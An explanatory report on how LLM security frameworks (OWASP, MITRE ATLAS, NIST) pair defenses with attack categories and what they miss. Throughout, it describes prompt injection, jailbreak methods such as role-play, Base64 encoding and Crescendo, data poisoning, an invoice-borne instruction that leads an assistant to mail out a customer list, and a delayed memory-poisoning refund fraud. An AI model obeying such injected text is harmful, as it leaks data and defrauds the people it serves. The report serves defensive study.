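# Gaps left when LLM defenses are organized by attack category

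## Attack lists for language models and the controls attached to them

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and follow instructions. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and office assistants. Some of these products can read private files, send messages or change records, which makes them worth attacking. Several organizations publish frameworks that name the attacks and recommend controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. The frameworks also use the words "mitigation" and "defense" for these measures.

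Most of this guidance pairs each named threat with a description and a set of controls. A security team can work down the list and check that it has something in place for each entry. If the team organizes its defenses this way, what happens when an attack is missing from the list or spans several entries depends partly on how the applications work and partly on what the list was meant to do.

### What the model reads

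A language model in a product usually receives more than the user's question. The application around it assembles a longer text, called the context, and passes it to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. Its context opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to be helpful and concise. It then includes an earlier question about a company's net income, the model's answer, and a new question about operating cash flow. The application also fetches documents that seem relevant, in this case the company's published results, and adds them to the context, a step called retrieval-augmented generation. Some applications also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions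 that they add to the context in later ones.

A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as read a file or send a message. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools, often with stored memory. An agent asked to arrange a meeting might call a calendar tool, read the free hours it returns, and then call a mail tool to send the invitation. The result of each call goes into the model's context and influences the next step.

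Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' weaknesses to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Respan, a company that sells security tests for agents, explains in its guide to the subject that language models have no such separation. The system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive in one stream, and anything in it can work as an instruction.

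An attacker therefore has several ways in, and Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. An attacker with query access types into the application like any other user. One with resource control can alter a document or web page that the application will later fetch. Training data control lets an attacker insert or change some of the examples the model learns from. Model control lets an attacker change the model's internal parameters, for instance because the developer has released them openly. The model's output also matters, because if an application runs it as a command without human supervision, anyone who can steer the output can influence what the computer does.

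### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it act against the intentions of its developer or user. The user types it in direct injection, while in indirect injection a third party places it in content the application will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, an attacker could write on a web page that the assistant reading it is not permitted to use its search function. If the assistant obeys, it will stop searching, and the user may never learn why.

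A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In one old method, the user asks the model to play a character who has no restrictions. In another, the user puts the forbidden request into an encoding such as Base64, which the model can read but which its safety training may not have covered. A jailbreak can also take several turns. In the Crescendo attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker leads the model to a forbidden answer through a series of prompts that seem harmless. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injections, which subvert the purpose of the application rather than the model's refusals. One text can do both, and the NIST taxonomy classifies jailbreaks as a type of direct prompting attack.

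Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the data a model learns from. Many developers train on collections of web pages, and the publisher of a collection may supply only a list of addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages. The poisoned examples might teach the model to suggest insecure code or to drop its restrictions whenever a certain phrase appears.

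A control for this trick is to have the publisher record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each page. The developer then checks each downloaded page against its hash, which exposes any page that has changed since the publisher recorded it. The check can't detect a page that was malicious from the start. For such pages, Vassilev and colleagues mention data filtering, but they warn that poisoned examples in a large collection may be very hard to detect. A control can therefore work well against one variant of an attack category and miss another.

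### The OWASP Top 10 lists

The best-known list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation whose older Top 10 for web applications is a standard reference among programmers. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023. The second edition, the 2025 list, is dated November 18, 2024, and OWASP (2026) published the third on August 3, 2026. Each entry explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The list is intended for developers, system architects, security teams and the executives responsible for them.

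When the project began, the risks were theoretical. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which is largely avoidable with enough care. Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable. The earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. In 2026, practitioners' votes still made up three quarters of the weighting, and a record of real incidents made up the rest.

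Press accounts disagree on the order of the new ranking. Cyber Security News, for example, printed a table with Unbounded Consumption last. The table below uses the order in SC Media, whose article OWASP helped produce. Respan gives the same order, as does Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document directly. The columns on the right show the rank of each entry's nearest predecessor, which in some cases had a different name.

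| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorized channel, including logs and tool calls | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 | 8 |
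| 4 | Supply Chain | Outside models, datasets or add-ons that are compromised or are not what they claim to be | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Manipulation of data or models during training, fine-tuning, retrieval or distribution | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that causes outages, heavy costs or theft of the model by copying | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output on which people or software rely | 9 | 9 |
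| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of system prompts, tool descriptions or policies not intended for users | 7 | none |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index through which an application finds related text | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Use of model output in other software without adequate checks | 5 | 2 |

These ten entries mix attacks with design weaknesses and outcomes. Prompt injection and poisoning are attacks. Excessive Agency is a weakness in application design and, by Respan's account of the entry, applies whatever caused the model to misbehave. Sensitive Information Disclosure is an outcome, and Misinformation can occur without an attacker. A single event can therefore correctly fall under several entries. Problems under one entry can also worsen those under another. Invicti reports that OWASP treats Hidden Context Exposure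 as an amplifier, because an attacker who has seen the instructions can target a prompt injection better, and one who has seen the tool descriptions knows what an overpowered agent could do.

OWASP limits its list to ten entries, which affects which threats get their own name. In 2025 it merged the old entry on model theft into Unbounded Consumption and split the one on insecure plugins between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. In 2026 it placed several newer threats under existing headings, including instructions hidden in images or sound and insecure code from programming assistants. According to Respan, adding thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. That is a fair editorial decision, but it creates a problem for anyone who pairs controls with headings. A company may have bought a filter for Prompt Injection when the entry was mainly about text, and that filter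 would not cover the sound-based attacks the heading now includes. The entry numbers also change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption, so an old security questionnaire can point to the wrong risk.

None of this is a failure by OWASP's own standard, because its lists are meant for awareness and guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes their purpose as helping developers and security staff improve and prioritize their work. A ranking of the most critical risks leaves out less critical ones by design. The trouble comes from how people use the lists. OWASP's documents have no legal force, yet, as Respan observes, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A baseline used this way easily becomes a checklist.

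OWASP has also moved away from a purely attack-by-attack view. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Wilson calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do, assuming that someone will sometimes fool them. Some practitioners doubt that restriction is the right remedy. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected in ReversingLabs to the high rank of Excessive Agency, arguing that giving an AI system less freedom to act makes it less able to find and repair its own security gaps.

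A second list covers agents. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Its entries include goal hijacking and rogue agents, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model acts, using tools and memory and causing effects elsewhere. But many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two. OWASP advises teams to read both lists and states that neither is complete on its own.

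### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, organizes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) by what an attacker is trying to achieve. ATLAS became public in 2021, according to Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025). It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that conventional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

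ATLAS is a matrix whose columns are tactics, MITRE's word for an attacker's immediate goals. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, which run from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) through initial access and password theft to exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. Each column lists the techniques that serve its tactic, 101 in all by the August 2026 count in Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. In one technique, the attacker acquires an organization's public datasets and models to build a stand-in for its system and rehearse the attack on it. MITRE also grades techniques by maturity, with labels such as feasible, demonstrated and realized.

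Fourteen of the 16 tactics correspond directly to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one, have no counterpart there. On this view, an attack on an AI system is mostly an ordinary intrusion with some unusual steps. MITRE has expanded the matrix as AI systems have changed. In October 2025 it added lateral movement, the passage from one component to another. It also names agents as attractive targets because they commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account.

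MITRE (2023) intends ATLAS for informing analysts and developers, assessing threats, sharing reports of real attacks, and red teaming, in which an organization attacks its own systems to find weak points. The matrix suits these uses better than a top-ten list because an analyst can lay out an intrusion as a path across its columns. MITRE notes that attackers often combine techniques for running malicious code with techniques from all the other tactics. It also publishes mitigations.

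### NIST AI 100-2

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2) is a work of terminology. An earlier edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), aimed to create a common language for later standards and practice guides. The March 2025 edition has the same aim, and its authors come from NIST, the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security, a university and a company. The guidance is voluntary, and its terms and definitions are "not intended to be exhaustive".

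Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, what the attacker wants, and what access and knowledge the attacker has. For systems that generate text or images, they distinguish four goals: making the system unavailable to others, making it work against its intended purpose, obtaining private information, and misusing it by getting around the owner's restrictions. Because goal and method are separate dimensions, the same method can appear under several goals. The index lists prompt injection under all four and data poisoning under two.

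The taxonomy attaches mitigations to classes of attack and acknowledges their limits. It lists many controls against direct prompt injection, from safety training to input and output filters, but reports that current models remain highly vulnerable to it. It therefore also recommends designing the application on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

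The three approaches divide the same event in different ways. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction, and an LLM assistant with access to the company's mail reads it and sends the customer list to a stranger. OWASP's list would classify the hidden instruction as Prompt Injection, the needless permission to send mail as Excessive Agency, and the leak as Sensitive Information Disclosure. An analyst using ATLAS would record a series of steps ending in exfiltration. The NIST taxonomy would classify the event as a single indirect prompt injection attack after deployment, by an attacker who had resource control and wanted private information. That classification covers the event as a whole but has no category for the mail permission, without which the assistant could not have sent the list.

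## How defenses come to be paired with attack categories

A company that wanted to prevent the invoice attack would have to decide which controls defend against which threats. The simplest way to record these decisions is a table with a row for each attack category and a column for each control. A mark in a cell means that somebody considers the control a defense against that category. A reader can convert both OWASP's entries and MITRE's data into such a table.

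### The pairing table

The small example below takes its three rows from the OWASP list. The letters are the marks, which the company adds in three rounds.

| Attack category | Input filter | Hash check on training data | Fewer permissions | Human approval of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | A | | C | C |
| Data and Model Poisoning | | A | | |
| Excessive Agency | | | A | B |

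The A marks alone form a one-to-one table, pairing each category with its own control. The B mark gives Excessive Agency a second control, so the table becomes one-to-many, where a category can have several controls but no two categories share one. The C marks make the table many-to-many by recording that tighter permissions and human approval also limit what a successful prompt injection can do.

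A team using the A marks would rely on the input filter to catch the hidden instruction in the invoice. The row would list no other defense, even though an approval step could still stop the email if the filter missed the instruction. The C marks add the approval step to that row, where the team would look for it.

Coverage is the share of listed threats that have at least one entry. In the example, it is three out of three after the first round, so later marks do not raise it. Coverage doesn't measure how well the controls work. The hash check is marked as a defense against poisoning even though it cannot detect a page that was malicious from the start. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation for prompt injection lowers the probability of an attack without reducing it to zero. The marks don't show this probability, so readers can easily mistake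 a fully marked table for a fully defended system.

Coverage also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides attacks into rows. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 named techniques. OWASP has one row for all of them, and ATLAS has four: one for prompt injection in general and one each for its direct, indirect and triggered variants. A filter that stopped 30 of CrowdStrike's techniques would get a mark in OWASP's single row but cover about 16 percent of CrowdStrike's list.

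### Mitigations in the OWASP list

OWASP's recommendations, read one entry at a time, look like a table that matches each entry with several defenses. Real Python mentions guardrails, which are filters and checks around the model, as one example of the mitigations.

The lists overlap, however. Agentic AI Secured's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) mapped to tools* matches the ten risks to six kinds of defense: input filtering, output encoding, narrow permissions for tools, human approval, sandboxing (running code in a closed-off environment) and logging. Since there are fewer kinds of defense than risks, some must serve more than one risk. AI Posture Check's *Excessive Agency (LLM06)* also recommends three of the six: minimal permissions, human confirmation of high-impact actions, and logs.

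OWASP's 2026 edition also maps its entries to ATLAS, NIST guidance, the agentic Top 10 and CWE, a catalog of software weaknesses. In September 2026, OWASP presented a separate crosswalk to established security and compliance frameworks. These links let a team find the same threat under another name, but they go out of date quickly. On July 31, 2026, MITRE added a control on resource consumption that cites OWASP's tenth entry, Unbounded Consumption. Three days later, OWASP published the 2026 edition, which lists that entry sixth. Agentic AI Secured labels its map "2026" but still uses the 2025 numbers.

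### The links in ATLAS

MITRE records the pairing more explicitly by listing the techniques that each mitigation addresses. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, publishes a guide to ATLAS whose current version lists 178 techniques and 37 mitigations. The July 2026 MITRE data confirm both figures. The total of 178 is made up of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower variants.

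ATLAS has 37 mitigations for 178 techniques, so the techniques cannot each have a control of their own. MITRE has recorded 338 links between mitigations and techniques, about 5 percent of the 6,586 possible pairs. Every mitigation is linked to at least two techniques, so ATLAS has no one-to-one pairs.

Memory Hardening, a set of protections for an agent's stored notes, comes closest to a defense paired with a single attack. MITRE links it only to the poisoning of an agent's context and to the variant of that attack that targets memory. By contrast, MITRE links limits on the number of queries to 16 techniques. The same limit can hinder someone who is copying the model, overloading it, running up its owner's bill or refining an attack by trial and error. One attack can also have several mitigations. Prompt injection has seven, and the misuse of an agent's tools has twelve.

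Of the 178 techniques, 79 have two or more mitigations, 40 have one, and 59 have none. Not all of the 59 are gaps. Fourteen are variants of a technique that has a mitigation. Twenty, including some of those fourteen, belong to reconnaissance or to the stage in which attackers gather their own resources, and a defender can do little about activities such as reading technical blogs. In other cases, the mitigation applies to the next step of the attack. MITRE has linked no mitigation to placing a malicious prompt in an inbox or document that an agent will read, but it has linked several to the prompt injection that follows.

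The marks vary in meaning. MITRE counts red teaming as a mitigation and links it to 33 techniques, more than any other mitigation. It is the only mitigation linked to one of them, unauthorized changes to an agent's configuration. Red teaming can show that an attacker could rewrite the agent's approval rules, but someone then has to fix the problem with another control, so the mark in that row represents a plan to look for the weakness.

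Generative AI Guardrails is linked to 23 techniques, and MITRE's description of it covers eight kinds of safeguard, including screening user prompts, checking retrieved documents, validating tool calls and detecting leaked secrets. A company that has bought only a prompt filter could therefore mark the whole column and claim to address all 23 techniques. Many-to-many tables are more accurate than one-to-one tables, but they let a company mark many techniques as covered on the basis of a single product.

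MITRE discourages this reading. It recommends pairing written guidelines for the model with guardrails, and pairing safety training with both. In the entry on memory, it warns that content filtering does not replace access control or the ability to restore an earlier state.

### How ATLAS has grown

The table has gained many rows since ATLAS began. The October 2021 release notes (MITRE, 2021) give no count of mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the figures for September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS: the adversarial threat matrix for AI systems* gives those for February 2026.

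| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

Between September 2025 and July 2026, MITRE's list grew 59 percent, from 112 to 178 techniques and sub-techniques, while the number of mitigations grew 42 percent. MITRE also switched to monthly releases, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), MITRE's research partnership with companies. A company that had marked all 112 entries as covered in September 2025 and then changed nothing would have covered at most 63 percent of the July 2026 list, even though its defenses were as good as before.

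OWASP's list, by contrast, is fixed at ten entries, so a company with a control for each one in 2025 could still report ten out of ten in 2026, even though OWASP has since placed new threats under the old headings. Coverage is therefore hard to compare over time with either list.

Catalogs of this kind normally have far fewer mitigations than techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK, the older framework on which MITRE modeled ATLAS, has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations for company networks. That is about 16 techniques and sub-techniques for each mitigation, compared with about five in ATLAS. Measures such as limited permissions help against many kinds of intrusion, so a framework that gave each technique its own mitigation would mostly repeat itself.

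### Courses, textbooks and surveys

If the frameworks are many-to-many, the stricter pairing might come from the way people teach them. The evidence is mixed.

EC-Council's professional course on attacking AI systems has 30 practical labs covering more than 20 attack techniques, including at least 15 of the 178 ATLAS techniques. The course is organized by technique, as one would expect of training for attackers. In notes on AttackIQ Academy's free ATLAS course, a student similarly treats the matrix as a source of techniques for penetration tests, in which a hired tester tries to break into a client's system.

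An explainer from CrowdStrike, a security company, comes closer to following each attack with its defenses. It goes through an older version of the OWASP list one entry at a time and gives mitigations after each. It keeps OWASP's names as headings so that teams can match the content to their internal controls and risk registers.

A Packt textbook on securing Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service is organized differently. It covers attacks in one chapter based on ATLAS, then compliance standards, and then explains how to secure the service and the systems connected to it. The later chapters teach readers to protect a component regardless of which attack reaches it. The book covers machine learning in general, and its reference to 12 stages in ATLAS is out of date.

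The sample of two courses, one textbook and one explainer is small and includes no university syllabus. It shows that some material is taught attack by attack and some is taught in other ways, but not which approach is more common.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a research survey, screened 2,217 search results and kept 156 works that propose attacks, defenses or both. It added 42 more that those works cite, for a total of 198. The survey classifies each defense by the threats it mitigates and by the phase of development or operation in which it applies, so a team can look up defenses to use before deployment as well as defenses against poisoning.

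Moia and colleagues found that many earlier surveys of attacks and defenses each covered a single class of attack, such as privacy attacks or jailbreaks. Such a survey can compare defenses within its class, but it cannot show whether any of them would help against other classes. They also note that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, so two surveys may test defenses against different attacks under the same name.

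### The case for pairing

Pairing each flaw with a fix has worked well in web security. Parameterized queries are one example. Respan gives another, output encoding, which stops a browser from running text that a visitor has submitted and works because browsers can distinguish markup from text. Each measure removes most of the problem it addresses, so a table with one good control per row describes the situation fairly well. Language models lack a boundary like the one between markup and text, so security teams have inherited the table format without the kind of fix that made it work.

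The format still has practical advantages. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It recommends ATLAS as a way to avoid that habit, which critics usually blame on lists, because common names give people something definite to discuss when they model threats. A set of study notes called *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* says that the list is not comprehensive but is useful for turning vague anxiety into items that a team can review in a planning meeting.

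Pairing also helps managers assign work. MITRE labels each mitigation as policy, AI engineering or conventional security, and lists the phases in which it applies. For example, configuring an agent's permissions is a conventional security task at deployment, while safety training belongs to the people who build and evaluate the model. These labels help a manager send each control to a team that knows how to implement it, which would be harder with a general instruction to make the system safe.

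Auditors benefit in a similar way. AI Posture Check assigns questions 21 to 25 of its questionnaire to Excessive Agency, so an auditor can trace an answer back to a named risk. A chatbot that retrieves documents faces different threats from a fraud detector, so EC-Council suggests filtering the ATLAS matrix for a particular system and then looking for missing defenses. MITRE provides a web application for annotating the matrix.

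Security teams often display the result as a heatmap, with colored cells for the techniques they can detect or prevent. A project described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* goes beyond ATT&CK heatmaps by also measuring how fully a team has implemented its detection and how good that detection is. These measurements improve the evidence about rows already in the table but don't add missing rows.

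### How the pairing narrows

None of the published tables described here pairs attacks and defenses strictly one-to-one. The pairings narrow toward one-to-one in stages, as an attack gets a name, a control and a test.

An attack usually gets a name after someone has carried it out. MITRE's maturity labels, for example, call a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. Even the lowest label requires a successful attempt, so the matrix excludes attacks that nobody has tried. OWASP's voting leaves more room for anticipated threats. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. Even so, researchers had described prompt injection years before the vote.

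Controls are added after attacks are named, just as research on defenses tends to follow research on attacks. MITRE added memory poisoning to its catalog in September 2025 and a control for it, Memory Hardening, on October 29. It has not linked the control to any other attack since. The control's recommendations include keeping each user's stored notes separate, which would presumably also reduce leaks between users, but the table doesn't show that benefit.

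A defense can become even narrower when someone implements it. Security Arsenal (2026), a security vendor, published an experimental rule that detects prompt injection by searching web logs for known jailbreak and override keywords. The vendor acknowledges that malicious input often looks like ordinary language, and it also advises monitoring what agents do with their tools. But a company that installed only the keyword rule could still mark the Prompt Injection row as covered, even though CrowdStrike's taxonomy lists more than 185 prompt injection techniques.

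A defense and its test can come from the same source. MITRE advises teams to use observed guardrail failures to update both detection logic and evaluation datasets. For red teaming, it recommends choosing attacks from ATLAS and turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which check that an old problem has not returned. This is sound practice for catching old problems, but it becomes misleading when a team treats the same tests as a measure of protection against the whole attack category.

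Suppose a team collects 100 published injection prompts, writes a filter that recognizes their wording, and then tests it on the same 100 prompts. If the filter blocks 95, the team learns that it recognizes most of the prompts it was built from, but learns little about how it would handle a new phrasing or a harmful request with no suspicious wording. An independent set of injection prompts would be a better test, but it would still cover only one attack category and its paired defense.

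MITRE's guidance recommends broader red teaming that examines the complete system, including permissions, data flows and human workflows, and uses human testers who adapt to the defenses they encounter. It also suggests trying to chain tools into harmful actions, which a team that tests one category at a time could easily leave out.

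## Threats that no category names

Testing one attack category at a time also misses every threat that lacks a category. If a security team keeps a table with a row for each attack and a column for each control, it can find a missing control by looking for an empty cell. A threat that nobody has written down has no row, so a company can report complete coverage while facing it.

### Why a row can be missing

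Some threats are too new to have a category. ATLAS includes only attacks that someone has shown to work, so it had no entry for memory poisoning until September 2025, although companies were already selling assistants that kept notes between sessions.

Other threats develop too slowly to fit a category entry that describes a single event. An instruction saved in an agent's notes today may have no effect until the agent reads them weeks later. By then the original session is over, and a control that checks one session at a time can no longer examine it.

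Harm can also arise between agents that each work as intended. A billing agent may rely on a support agent's summary with no indication that the summary repeats text from a stranger's email. A list of attack categories might cover the email and the billing agent's permissions but not the trust between the two agents.

Some harm involves no attacker. An agent can misread its goal or pursue it in a way its owner never intended, and a list of attacks has no obvious place for such failures.

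Three studies from 2026 tried to measure how much the published frameworks and defenses leave out. One examined recorded incidents, one the design of multi-agent systems, and one the research literature.

### Incidents checked against the OWASP list

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. Each case study is MITRE's step-by-step account of an attack by a real intruder or by researchers testing a system. Ogbanufe and Agrawal used directed content analysis, which means they fixed the categories in advance and then decided which of them fit each case study. They found substantial but uneven agreement between the frameworks, with three kinds of gaps.

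OWASP's list has no categories for an attacker's preparations, such as collecting an organization's public models to practice attacks on, because the list is meant to describe weaknesses that developers can fix. The gap therefore matters less to developers than to analysts who watch for early signs of an attack.

Attack categories can also miss vulnerabilities specific to one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images or sound. OWASP's 2026 edition partly closes this gap by including image and sound attacks under existing headings.

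The remaining gap is in the other direction, because the ATLAS cases underrepresent some OWASP categories. This is to be expected, since ATLAS catalogs attackers' behavior and OWASP's list also includes accidents. When a model invents a legal citation without any prompting from an attacker, the error belongs under OWASP's Misinformation entry, but MITRE would have little reason to write a case study about it.

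Both frameworks contain only what people had already described, so this comparison can't reveal a threat missing from both. The sample is also a snapshot from a growing collection. Companies and researchers choose which incidents to disclose, so the 52 cases don't show how often each kind of attack occurs.

### Threats between agents

Finding threats that nobody has reported requires a different starting point. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) starts from the design of systems in which several agents divide up a task, share memory and send each other messages. The team compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and had a generative AI model search it, component by component, for possible threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified specialist in agent systems did the first review, and the team then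 revised or removed candidates that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

One of their invented scenarios shows how problems can arise between agents even when no single agent fails. A company runs 45 customer service agents in three groups, for general support, technical problems and billing, and a separate team monitors each group. A customer writes that a service has stopped working but the charges continue. General support passes the case to a technical agent, which finds a billing error and passes it to billing. The billing agent needs a technical repair first. In the scenario, 18 percent of the week's contacts are passed back and forth like this, yet each team sees its own agents behaving normally.

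Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 frameworks on each of the 193 threats. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct, specific mitigation. They defined a framework's coverage as the share of threats on which it scored at least 2. The table shows the three highest results, ATLAS's result, and the lowest.

| Framework | Coverage | Share with a direct and specific mitigation |
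|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by researchers at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

OWASP's 65.3 percent amounts to 126 threats. Its guidance includes a specific mitigation for 28 of them and only moderate or indirect advice on the other 98. It has very little on the remaining 67 threats, which fall outside the 126.

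The paper's abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. Taken literally, that is impossible, because a framework's overall coverage is a weighted average of its coverage in the nine categories. A framework with 65.3 percent overall must reach at least 65.3 percent in one of them.

The authors probably meant the finding to apply to the frameworks as a group. In the analysis section, they average the scores of all 16 frameworks within each category and treat 1.6 as the level at which a majority of frameworks offer meaningful guidance. No category reaches that level. Memory poisoning comes closest, at 1.578, and non-determinism is lowest, at 1.231. OWASP alone averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance. Since no threat can score above 3, OWASP must have scored at least 2 on 11 of those 19, which is a majority.

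The group average also depends on which documents are in the group. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, for instance, lower the average, but they are a set of ethical worksheets that nobody would choose as the main defense against a prompt injection.

The authors built their list of threats in a way that favors finding gaps. They required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single models, and they wanted to avoid repeating what NIST had published, including its AI Risk Management Framework. This kept familiar threats from crowding the list, but that framework was also one of the 16 they scored. It received 48.7 percent, and a framework will naturally score lower on a list meant to leave out what it already covers.

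Some of the 193 threats may also never matter in practice. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as plausible attack routes but do not claim that each one works against a real product. Five received the lowest score under every framework. Three of those involve two specialized planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search (which tries out many possible sequences of actions) and hierarchical task networks (which break a task into smaller ones). The fourth involves exploiting efficiency and resource limits. The fifth is a leftover group called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", for which it is hard to imagine a specific mitigation.

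The paper cites the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which predates MITRE's entry on memory poisoning, so ATLAS would probably score higher today. The percentages are more useful as a rough ranking at one point in time than as a measure of how exposed a company is. But the general finding has support elsewhere. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, concluded in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) that existing frameworks provide foundations but leave significant gaps.

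### Attacks that take weeks

Memory poisoning had the highest average score of the nine categories, but this does not necessarily mean that slow attacks are covered. A framework can include memory poisoning without addressing the delay that makes it hard to detect.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) illustrates the delay with a hypothetical customer service agent. A customer reports a missing refund and attaches a receipt. Microscopic print on the receipt instructs the agent to memorize a rule that it should approve a certain user's future refund requests above $500 without verification. The agent handles the ticket normally and stores the rule in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the rule and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of the two sessions show a routine ticket and a routine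 refund.

Researchers have shown that the first half of such an attack is practical. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries and had an injection success rate of 98.2 percent.

ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list both have an entry for memory poisoning. A company could mark that entry as covered after installing a filter that inspects each session separately. In the refund example, such a filter would have to catch the rule when the agent stored it, because the later request looks ordinary. To catch the attack afterwards, the company would need to keep records for months that link each stored note to its source and to every decision based on it.

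To find out how much research addresses such delays, Chu built a grid with seven layers and four time spans. The layers are the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the outside software and models it depends on, and the logs and oversight through which people hold it to account. Chu argues that each layer needs its own controls. The time spans describe the delay between planting an attack and the resulting harm:

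- The harm occurs in the same model response.
- It occurs later in the same session.
- It occurs in a later session, through something the agent has stored.
- It has no connection to sessions, either because behavior drifts gradually or because someone has trained a dormant trigger into the model.

Chu kept 116 of the 1,634 records returned by a search covering January 2021 to April 2026. Some papers belonged in more than one cell of the grid, so there were 144 placements. Of these, 105, or 73 percent, concerned attacks that begin and end within a session. Only nine were in the six cells, out of 28, that combine the three highest layers with the two longest time spans.

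Chu also placed 15 classes of defense on the grid and found no defense for seven cells. The table lists those cells with the number of papers in each.

| Layer | When the harm occurs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Later in the session | 9 |
| Underlying model | In a later session | 4 |
| Underlying model | Drift or dormant trigger | 6 |
| Tools | Drift or dormant trigger | 3 |
| Coordination between agents | Drift or dormant trigger | 1 |
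| Outside software and models | In a later session | 1 |
| Outside software and models | Drift or dormant trigger | 0 |

According to Chu, three of the seven cells contain documented attacks: the one for tools, the one for coordination, and the first of the two for outside software and models. This count is probably too low. The three cells for the underlying model hold 19 placements, and the survey's discussion of the one for dormant triggers describes NeuroStrike, an attack on the individual neurons responsible for a model's safe behavior. The survey is also inconsistent about the empty cells, since an earlier passage lists only four as lacking defenses.

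One author did all the coding, and no second person checked the placements. Chu states that no cell count is reliable to better than plus or minus one, so the two cells that hold one paper each may contain no documented attack.

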